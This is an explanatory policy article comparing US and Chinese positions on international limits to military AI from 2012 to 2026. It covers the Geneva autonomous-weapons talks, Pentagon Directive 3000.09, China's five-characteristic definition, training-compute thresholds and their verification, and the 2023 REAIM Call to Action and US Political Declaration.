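# United States and Chinese Positions on International Limits to Military AI, 2012 to 2026

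## Background: limiting the use of military AI and limiting its training

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces or intelligence services use for any purpose, from logistics and analysis to targeting and weapons. Governments have argued over international limits on it since the 2010s. They began with talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Later they discussed military AI at dedicated summits, in the UN General Assembly and in meetings between American and Chinese leaders. The United States and China have the most advanced AI and the most at stake in any limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that Chinese models trail American models by about seven months, a gap too short for either government to ignore what the other's military is building.

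Most of this diplomacy concerns how armed forces may use AI. A separate group of proposals, largely from researchers, would limit the training of advanced AI models.

### What armed forces use AI for

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) lists military uses of AI ranging from intelligence analysis to routine back-office work. They include decision-support systems, which sort reports and sensor data and set out options for a commander. They also include targeting systems, which propose particular people, vehicles or buildings to strike; a person may or may not examine each proposal carefully. Autonomous drones, another use, steer themselves and find their own targets. A drone that also attacks without further human action is an autonomous weapon. Armies have already fielded new AI tools in Gaza and Ukraine (Horowitz and Kahn, *Military AI Adoption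 Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*).

Many proposed rules would require human control, meaning that a person must make a decision or be able to stop it. Governments differ on how much involvement this takes. For a targeting system, it could mean an hour of review or a single click to approve a target.

Some of these systems are built specifically for military use, but the language model that drafts a commander's options may be the same one that a company sells for writing business letters. Partly for this reason, some researchers would limit the training of models, before anyone has decided what they will be used for.

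### Use, development and training

A use limit restricts how a military may employ an existing AI system, for example by requiring an operator's approval before a drone fires on a person. A development limit restricts what systems a military may research, build or test. A training limit is a development limit that forbids training AI models above a set size, usually measured in computing operations.

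Earlier arms control agreements have limited both the use and the development of weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an example of each in the notes to its draft treaty for the United States and China. An international protocol on blinding lasers bans armed forces from using them and states from transferring them, but it does not ban testing. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited development by capping US and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which hindered work on larger warheads but left existing ones in place.

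For AI, limits on use and limits on training cover very different systems. The software that lets a drone recognize a truck can be small. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) includes an open-source vision model that took about 7.6 × 10^21 operations to train, some 13,000 times fewer than the 10^26 often mentioned as a threshold. A training limit at 10^26 would not apply to a drone that uses such a model. A ban on autonomous weapons would still allow a classified laboratory to train the largest model in the world, as long as people approved any strikes it was used for.

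*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of computing limits. It hypothesizes that the amount of computing tracks specific risks more closely in military applications than in AI generally. That may hold for large models used in analysis and planning, but small drone models are an obvious problem for the hypothesis.

### What a training limit counts

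Developers train a language model by feeding it text in small pieces called tokens, roughly word fragments, and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations this takes. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) gives the reasoning behind the usual estimate. To process one token, a model performs about two operations for each parameter. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change costs about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

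training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with one trillion (10^12) parameters on twenty trillion (2 × 10^13) tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. These proportions are realistic, since one method in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) pairs a trillion parameters with 26.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.59 × 10^26 operations.

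A training limit at 10^26 would forbid that run, but the developer could still do a slightly smaller one by cutting the text to about 16.7 trillion tokens or the model to about 830 billion parameters. The limit also would not stop anyone from running an existing model of any size or using it for military purposes.

Drafters of a limit on training compute would have to decide which operations count. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and compute estimates conventionally count only those. *UberWeb* (2026) uses this method to estimate 1.3 × 10^24 operations for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Counting all 400 billion would give a figure about thirty times higher. Developers also train models further after the main run, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from scores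 on them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes the compute used to generate those answers in its estimate. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts reinforcement learning as part of a training run, which avoids a large loophole.

Domestic regulation already used the figure of 10^26 operations. The Biden administration adopted it in an executive order of October 2023 to single out models for attention, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Neither forbids training above its threshold. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest training runs are now well above 10^26. In *AI*, the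 newsletter writer Parekh (2026) relays a New York Times count of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A limit at 10^26 operations would still cover fewer models than one might expect from these numbers. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic now favors a regulatory threshold of 10^25. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute. A reply to the post adds that the largest Claude models may well exceed 10^26.

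Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which this amount falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, what takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. A fixed cap therefore slows progress without stopping it, as Finke also stresses. For this reason, the draft treaty pairs its cap of 10^24 operations with restrictions on research.

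Limits could also be based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its main training run. Kaplan (2026) considers this option in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and sees drawbacks in it. Pretraining loss also does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. Rival militaries would find such a limit harder to verify than one on chips or power, because measuring loss requires access to the model, while chips and power lines are visible from outside.

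### How much force a text has

Governments have put their positions on military AI into texts of very different weight. The table ranks the main kinds, weakest first.

| Instrument | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement or readout (a government's own summary of a meeting) | No legal force; each side may publish its own version | The November 2024 US-China statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
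| Political declaration | No legal force, but states endorse one agreed wording | The US-drafted Political Declaration on military AI of 2023 |
| General Assembly resolution | A recommendation to all UN members, usually with a public record of votes | Resolutions on autonomous weapons |
| Consensus decision under a treaty | Every member has accepted it; it can open negotiations on new law | Decisions of the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who meet in Geneva |
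| Binding treaty with verification | Law for its parties, with agreed means of checking | The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms |

A binding treaty without verification, such as the protocol on blinding lasers, belongs just below the last row. The middle of the ranking is debatable. A government that endorses a political declaration has accepted its text, but a General Assembly resolution can pass with many votes without being accepted by the governments that voted against it. Decisions in Geneva are made by consensus, so they have every member's assent, but any single member can block them.

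Many treaties let a party withdraw after a notice period, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires the departing state to name the extraordinary events behind its decision. Finke concludes that if neither great power could switch off the other's computers, reputation would be the main reason to comply with an AI agreement. If he is right, treaties and declarations differ less in how violations are punished than in how precisely they define a violation and who can detect one.

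### Four questions for every text

Many texts on military AI restrict nothing. They only set up a channel for talks or record a shared concern. Lonergan treats the dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. When a text does restrict something, it matters whether it restricts use, development or training.

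Whether a limit binds a state depends mostly on the ranking above, but also on whom the obligation covers, because a government can accept a rule for its companies without accepting one for itself. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each state agrees not to conduct training runs above the cap and, in a separate obligation, not to permit anyone within its jurisdiction to do so.

Domestic AI laws often exempt defense programs, meaning AI work by or for a military or intelligence service, including work by contractors and on classified computers. Much of what a rival would worry about happens in these programs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found such exemptions across its sample and named the EU AI Act, which excludes systems exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, as the clearest case. Governments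 may have military rules on AI, but they often do not publish them, so an outsider cannot tell whether the rules exist. The draft treaty contains no military exemption. Its listed exceptions are for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, although its technical body could approve others that it considers safe unless Washington or Beijing vetoes them.

Compliance with a limit on use is very hard to verify, because a foreign government could see little evidence of whether an officer weighed a targeting proposal or approved it without scrutiny. Training is easier to observe, because large runs need thousands of specialized chips at one site or several linked sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks: stopping forbidden training at known sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden sites. They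 expect the first two to stay feasible as the cap on training falls, and the search for hidden sites to fail first. They report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 of them would need just under four months at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, and nearly eight months at half speed. By this rough estimate, a hidden site of that size, at the edge of detection, could break a 10^26 limit within a year. A hundred chips could break a 10^24 limit in the same time. Lowering the cap covers more of the dangerous models but makes cheating much harder to find. Developers are also learning to spread one training run across several small clusters, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)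 identifies as a complication for any scheme that exempts small sites.

Besides using satellites, states can trace chip sales, pay informants and send inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that START brought hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, which verified missiles and bombers. Under the draft treaty, a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could start only after the state had reported all of its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility had approved the run in writing. Each country's inspectors could therefore veto such a run by the other's military, whether that was the Pentagon or China's People's Liberation Army.

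A limit on AI training that exempts defense programs would still allow the training that matters most to a rival, but covering those programs would require militaries to accept a new kind of restriction.

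## 2012 to 2022: the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

In 2014 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, two years after the Pentagon issued its policy on them. Over the next eight years the United States opposed a treaty, while China called for one covering a very small class of weapons. Neither government offered to limit what its own military could develop.

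### How the talks work

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text contains general rules, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, notes that the treaty has five protocols and that members could add another on autonomous weapons. A protocol binds only the states that accept it.

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began with informal expert meetings and in 2017 moved to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which works under a mandate from the members. In 2018 the group met in April and August (United Nations, *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2018). Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban, counted 84 countries at the April session. The talks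 were still going on when the CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in 2026.

The group and the members it reports to decide by consensus. They adopt the chair's text only if no delegation objects, so any one delegation can keep a proposal out of the final report or block a mandate to negotiate a treaty. By April 2018 twenty-six countries supported a ban, while the United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom had explicitly rejected one (Kania 2018, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

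Governments that lose patience with the CCW can negotiate outside it, as coalitions of states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, China and Russia joined neither treaty. The veto makes agreement in Geneva difficult, but it is also a large part of why the major military powers attend.

### The eleven guiding principles

The group's best-known agreed text is a list of eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's members endorsed in November 2019. Four of them concern law and responsibility:

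- International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons.
- Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use is lawful. It may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life.
- States must ensure accountability for these weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command.

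Three more apply before a weapon reaches the battlefield. A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. It should consider safeguards against hacking, theft and proliferation, including to terrorist groups. It should also assess and reduce risks during design and testing.

The other four are mostly about how to conduct the discussion. States should consider whether the technology could help armed forces comply with the law, and avoid describing machines in human terms. No measures should hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. The last is that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject.

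None of the principles prohibits a weapon. The duty to review new weapons comes closest to a development limit, but each state conducts its own review and need not share it. The state also judges whether *using* the weapon would be lawful, which leaves it free to build anything that has some lawful use. The principle on human-machine interaction does not specify how much control a person must have, or when, so it could be accepted both by a government that wants a person to approve every target and by one that thinks careful testing before launch is enough.

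### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate" human judgment

The American position in Geneva draws on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The first version took effect in November 2012, and the department replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. The directive uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon and includes supervised weapons, which can fire without an operator's approval but which the operator can stop.

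Both the 2012 directive and its 2023 revision require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the phrase has been central to the US position at the United Nations. He adds that changing it would have been very significant, and that the 2023 revision left it unchanged. Neither version defines the phrase, as the Arms Control Association noted in its account of the revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new text a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the old one.

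The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. A US government white paper of August 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls it a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon. According to the primer, human judgment means broader involvement than manual control of the weapon. It covers decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, including a decision that its use will comply with the law of war.

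Suppose a commander sends a drone into a ten-kilometer square for one hour, with orders to attack any air-defense radar it finds. The commander has decided where, when and why to use force and knows how the drone behaves, but nobody will look at the particular radar before the drone hits it. This could satisfy the directive, although it would violate a rule that a person must approve each target. The 2023 text adds one firm limit, which is that a weapon must complete its attacks within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the operator's intentions, and otherwise stop or request more input. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

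### How the Pentagon reviews a new weapon

Unless an exemption applies, a new autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. They check that the design allows for human judgment, confines the weapon to its intended time and area, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps the likelihood and consequences of failure low. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

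For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The reviewers look at test results under realistic conditions, operator training and a completed legal review. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon must go through both rounds again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

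Laboratories can do years of research and build prototypes before they need the three officials' first approval, which is required only before formal development. For major programs, formal development begins at Milestone B of the acquisition process. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. The definition of fielding also excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

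Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need the senior review. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against incoming attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. In 2023 the Pentagon extended this exemption to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Scharre observes that the new exemption, unlike the earlier one, does not require the weapon to be intercepting a sudden or massed attack.

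The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, the deputy secretary could not waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons.

Outsiders know little about how the procedure works in practice. Breaking Defense reported a statement implying that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. The outlet reasoned that either no proposal had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the requirement each time. Later official statements were more ambiguous. In September 2023 a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and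 deployment of these weapons, as well as notification of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in American drone strikes abroad. Foreign governments have no part in the procedure, and the department can rewrite it without consulting them.

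### Why the United States opposed a treaty

The Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. US officials have given several reasons for refusing an international ban.

In a March 2018 white paper, the US government argued that automated identification and tracking of targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. This is a reasonable objection to a ban on every autonomous function, but it has less force against narrower proposals, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The argument also assumes that the weapons perform in war as they did in tests.

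American officials have also said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its rivals do. This is an argument against giving up the weapons unilaterally, but not against a mutual limit that both sides could verify. The United States did not propose such a limit, and verification would have been hard because a software update can turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one.

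Kania reports that the American and British militaries considered a ban premature. At the time, governments had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, and in April 2018 the group's chair was still sorting national positions into four broad approaches to a definition. In December 2021 the US delegation rejected a binding treaty again and suggested a non-binding code of conduct.

### China's call for a ban on use

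China, by contrast, publicly supported a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Its December 2016 paper cited the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. On April 13, 2018, its delegation went further and said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as quoted by Kania, the delegation stressed that the ban would be "limited to use only".

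Under such a protocol, China and the United States could research, build, test and stockpile fully autonomous weapons but not use them. The blinding-laser protocol, which China had chosen as a model two years earlier, also allows testing. A ban on use alone has some value, because armed forces train less for weapons they expect never to use. But if one side kept a stockpile, the other would have to plan for a war in which the ban failed.

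On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania takes the timing as a sign that China's diplomatic position was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons. The contest did not contradict the delegation's statement, which had proposed no limits on development.

### Five characteristics and one drone

A few days earlier, China had submitted a new position paper that described lethal autonomous weapons by five characteristics. At the meeting, China argued that any definition should include them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. A hypothetical drone shows what they would cover. Its operator marks a search area on a map, sets it to look for tanks and launches it. The drone carries an explosive charge and can fly for an hour. It checks its camera images using a recognition model that engineers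 trained beforehand, and dives on the first tank it finds without human approval. The operator can call it back by radio. Under Directive 3000.09, this drone is plainly an autonomous weapon.

*Lethality* means a payload sufficient to kill. The drone has one. A surveillance drone or a radio jammer would not.

In the paper, *autonomy* means an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". Whether the drone qualifies depends on when the task begins. If the task begins at launch and the operator never uses the radio, no human intervenes. But if the task includes choosing the search area and the type of target, a human has controlled an important part of it. Someone decides where to send almost every weapon, so this broader interpretation would exclude nearly all weapons from the definition.

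*Impossibility of termination* means that nobody can stop the device once it has started. The operator's radio link is therefore enough to take the drone outside the definition, whatever its other properties. Kania notes that even a failsafe that shuts a system down after a malfunction would have the same effect. The wording leaves unclear whether the drone would meet this criterion while an enemy is jamming the link, which is when an army would most want it to act alone.

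*Indiscriminate effect* means that the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". A drone that looks for tanks and ignores buses falls outside this definition, even if it makes terrible mistakes, because it distinguishes between targets. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a new ban on weapons that do not distinguish at all would add little.

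*Evolution* means that the device learns by itself from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected. The drone does not do this, because its recognition model stays fixed during flight. Engineers may later install a better model, but that is an ordinary software update. Militaries also have a reason to avoid weapons that change themselves in the field, because earlier test results would no longer apply to them.

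The drone thus certainly has one of the five characteristics and, on one interpretation, a second. Removing its radio would arguably add impossibility of termination. To meet the full definition, it would also have to attack anything it came across, including its own side's troops, and teach itself abilities its designers had not foreseen, and it is hard to think of an army that would want such a weapon.

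### The papers of 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. The paper covered far more than autonomous weapons and asked major countries in particular to develop and use military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. Lonergan quotes its warning that AI could lead to "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and damage strategic stability. The paper set no limits that another state could check. China has continued to treat it as a basic statement of its position, citing it in a paper for the CCW's members (China, 2025).

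China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) was more specific. It divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It defined unacceptable weapons by the five characteristics from 2018, in almost the same words, and made explicit that the proposed prohibition covered only systems with all five. It also described the list as open to additions. Because a weapon must meet every item, each addition would narrow the prohibition.

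Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must remain under human control. A person must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with humanitarian law, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. These requirements are much stricter than anything in the definition of unacceptable weapons. The tank-hunting drone would probably meet them while its radio works, but not without a radio, because nobody could suspend it. It would not be unacceptable either, since it still selects its targets and does not learn. Many of the weapons that worry other governments would fall between the two categories, and China did not explain how states should treat them.

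The paper also went slightly further than a ban on use alone, suggesting a legal instrument to "prohibit such weapons systems", which could cover development. But it again named the blinding-laser protocol as the model. It asked countries to show more self-restraint in research and development, without describing what they should refrain from. Each country would choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, based on its situation.

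### A first step, or a definition that costs nothing

On a sympathetic reading, China's position is a cautious first step. In a forum that decides by consensus, only a narrow prohibition has much chance of adoption, and the 2022 paper argues that broader discussions would make any outcome harder to reach. It also invites more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so the definition need not be final. Kania cites research by Iain Johnston showing that, in some cases since Mao, China has accepted arms control commitments that constrained it. She also doubts that the PLA wants weapons beyond its control, because its command culture is highly centralized and commanders are reluctant to give even human subordinates much freedom.

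On a skeptical reading, China would give up nothing by banning weapons that meet all five characteristics in its definition, because such weapons have no obvious military use. The PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms defines an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The tank-hunting drone fits that definition well. Kania suggests that the ambiguity lets China side with supporters of a ban while it develops the weapons it wants. She adds that China may have hoped to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the issue. This would match the PLA's concept of legal warfare, the use of law to constrain and discredit an opponent.

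Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The drone contest shows that China was developing autonomous weapons, but Kania (2020) notes in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that militaries worldwide, including those of the United States and Russia, were pursuing such capabilities. The PLA's dislike of uncontrollable machines makes China's concern about human control more believable, but it also means that China would give up nothing by banning weapons that escape human control.

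Between 2018 and 2022, China kept its list of five characteristics and made explicit that a weapon must have all of them to be prohibited. If the proposal had been a first step, China would probably have widened the definition slightly over those four years, or at least dropped the requirement that a weapon have all five. The skeptical reading of the proposed prohibition is therefore the better one. The rule for acceptable weapons is harder to dismiss. A binding duty to keep every autonomous weapon open to suspension at any time would constrain any modern army, because it would rule out drones that keep attacking after losing contact. However, China left that rule to each country's discretion.

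### Development stayed a national matter

The American directive restricted development more than anything China published, because it can stop a weapon before formal development begins. But it is an internal Pentagon policy, not a commitment to anyone else. The Pentagon changed the exemptions in 2023, and a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. China asked all countries to restrain themselves but gave no standard for judging whether they had. Its 2018 paper, as Kania quotes it, opposed any prejudged outcome "which may impede the development of AI technology".

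Both governments also kept general-purpose AI out of their definitions. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. China's 2022 paper raises no humanitarian objection to autonomy outside the steps that lead to a strike, and gives reconnaissance drones as an example. A very large model that a military trained for intelligence analysis, planning or hacking would have needed no senior review under the directive and would have fallen outside China's proposed ban.

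## 2023: the US Political Declaration and the first REAIM summit

In February 2023, governments addressed military uses of AI that the Geneva talks had left out, such as software for intelligence analysis, planning and administration. At a summit in The Hague, the United States and China both endorsed a short text on responsible use. On the closing day, the United States published its own, more detailed text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

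### The Hague Call to Action

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) resulted from a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The Dutch foreign and defense ministries organized the summit, with South Korea as co-host. It covered far more than weapons, and participants did not negotiate a treaty. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023).

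Counts of the endorsing states differ slightly. The Dutch foreign minister put the number at more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (Hoekstra, 2023). *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, gives 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organizers had not invited. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse the text.

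The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) has 25 points. Most of them record shared observations, such as that nobody can fully anticipate how AI will affect warfare. One is that states may fall behind militarily if they adopt AI late, and may cause accidental harm if they adopt it without enough testing. The endorsers promise to work to ensure that people remain responsible and accountable for decisions. They also stress human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". An officer who receives hundreds of targeting proposals a day, for example, cannot examine each one.

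The endorsers make mild requests of governments, inviting them to develop national strategies and principles on military AI, train their people and exchange good practices. They ask companies to share their policies too, as far as national security and trade secrets allow. The only point that concerns model training is that states should collect and use data lawfully and check its quality from the early design phase. The text does not forbid any weapon, use or training run, and a government that publishes a strategy has already done most of what the endorsers ask.

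Human rights experts and academics pointed out at the time that the text was not binding and did not address AI-guided drones, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. Washington and Beijing could both sign it without changing anything they did. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that it is the only one of the three REAIM outcome documents that both governments endorsed. They already differed in The Hague over where to continue the discussions, with China recommending the United Nations and the United States putting forward its own framework.

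### The ten measures of the Political Declaration

The United States first released its declaration on February 16, 2023, with twelve measures and no other endorsers. After talks with other governments, the State Department relaunched it in November with ten measures. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks 2023) reproduces the November text and comments on each paragraph. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the declaration.

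The Declaration applies to all "military AI capabilities", which Steene and Jenks take to include weapons, decision-support systems, intelligence tools, and software for payroll and promotions. Its scope is much wider than that of Directive 3000.09.

Under the first measure, states should ensure that their military organizations adopt and implement the principles that follow. Under the second, states should take appropriate steps, "such as legal reviews", so that their forces use AI in line with international law. Because legal reviews are only an example, a state without them could point to training or to a procedure for reporting violations. States should also consider how AI could help to protect civilians.

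Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with high-consequence applications. Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's two rounds of review for autonomous weapons as an example. The measure is broader than the Pentagon's directive because it expressly includes systems other than weapons. A model used to advise commanders on whether to start a war could qualify, although each state decides which applications are high-consequence.

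Two measures deal with people. Relevant personnel should exercise appropriate care when they develop, deploy or use military AI. Those who use it or approve its use should receive enough training to understand its limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking.

The remaining five are closer to engineering:

- **Bias.** States should take proactive steps to minimize unintended bias. The word "unintended" leaves room for deliberate preferences. Steene and Jenks imagine promotion software that favors air-defense specialists because the army needs more of them.
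- **Auditability.** A state's own defense personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system.
- **Defined uses.** Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers should design it for them.
- **Testing.** Systems should undergo appropriate and rigorous testing within those uses and throughout their service life. For systems that continue to learn, states should make sure that critical safety features still work.
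- **Safeguards.** States should guard against failures, for instance by being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The possible damage determines how strict the safeguard should be.

### Rules for building a system, with no limit on its size

Most of these measures apply to development as well as use. Oversight, care, auditability, defined uses, testing and safeguards all begin before a system enters service. The declaration regulates how a military builds a system but leaves open whether the military may build it and how large the system may be.

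Suppose a defense ministry trains a language model on classified reports to draft operational plans. Under the declaration, a senior official should oversee the project if it could have serious consequences, engineers should document the training data, testers should measure how often the plans contain errors, and someone should be able to switch the model off. These measures are the same whether the training run takes 10^23 operations or 10^27. A cautious official could stop the larger run, but the declaration gives no reason to do so.

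The measure on defined uses could be an exception. A general-purpose model has no single explicit use when a developer trains it, and its value lies in tasks that nobody listed in advance. Read literally, the measure might therefore keep militaries from building such models, which would substantially limit development. Steene and Jenks instead present defined uses as an aid to design and testing, and a ministry could presumably comply by describing a separate use for each tool it builds on one large model. It is hard to believe that the Pentagon would have proposed anything stricter.

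Of the declaration's measures, auditability comes closest to what a training limit would require. A military that follows the declaration would already keep records similar to those it would have to report under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. However, Steene and Jenks stress that the measure gives nobody outside a state's defense establishment a right to see those records. The endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" on how they implement the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate.

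The declaration is not legally binding and creates no body to monitor its endorsers. It covers military organizations but does not mention civilian intelligence agencies such as the CIA.

### What changed between February and November

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, attributes the revision to the weak response to the first version. The table compares the November text with the February measures as listed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

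| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in decisions to use them | Deleted |
| National principles | Adopt, publish and implement | Adopt and implement |
| Legal compliance | "Effective steps" so that forces use AI only in lawful ways | "Appropriate steps" so that forces use AI in lawful ways |
| Senior oversight | All systems with high-consequence applications | Systems with high-consequence applications; the word "all" is gone |
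| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Phrase deleted |
| Audits | Auditable methods and data | Methods and data transparent to, and auditable by, the state's own defense personnel |
| Automation bias | Not mentioned | A risk that training should reduce |
| Deactivation | An ability that states should design into their systems | One example of an appropriate safeguard |
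| Exports | A topic for talks among endorsers | Deleted |

Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, regards the deletion of the provision on nuclear weapons as the one serious loss. Several states without nuclear weapons had feared that agreeing to constrain such weapons would legitimize them. He considers the other changes either improvements or very minor. The additions of automation bias and transparency are clearly improvements, since automation bias is a well-known danger of decision-support systems and transparency adds something to auditability. The negotiators also moved a commitment to continue discussions from the measures to a list of promises at the end of the text, removing only its reference to exports of military AI. Depp mistakenly writes that they abandoned it.

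Depp's verdict is too generous on two points. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" was the central American phrase in Geneva, and the revised declaration no longer contains it. On human judgment, the declaration retains only a duty to train people so that they can make "context-informed judgments" and a general reference to a responsible human chain of command. The measure on deactivation also became weaker. Under the February text, states were to build every military AI system so that they could disengage or deactivate it. The November text lists that ability only as an example of a safeguard, so a government can argue that a different one is appropriate for a drone that has lost its radio link.

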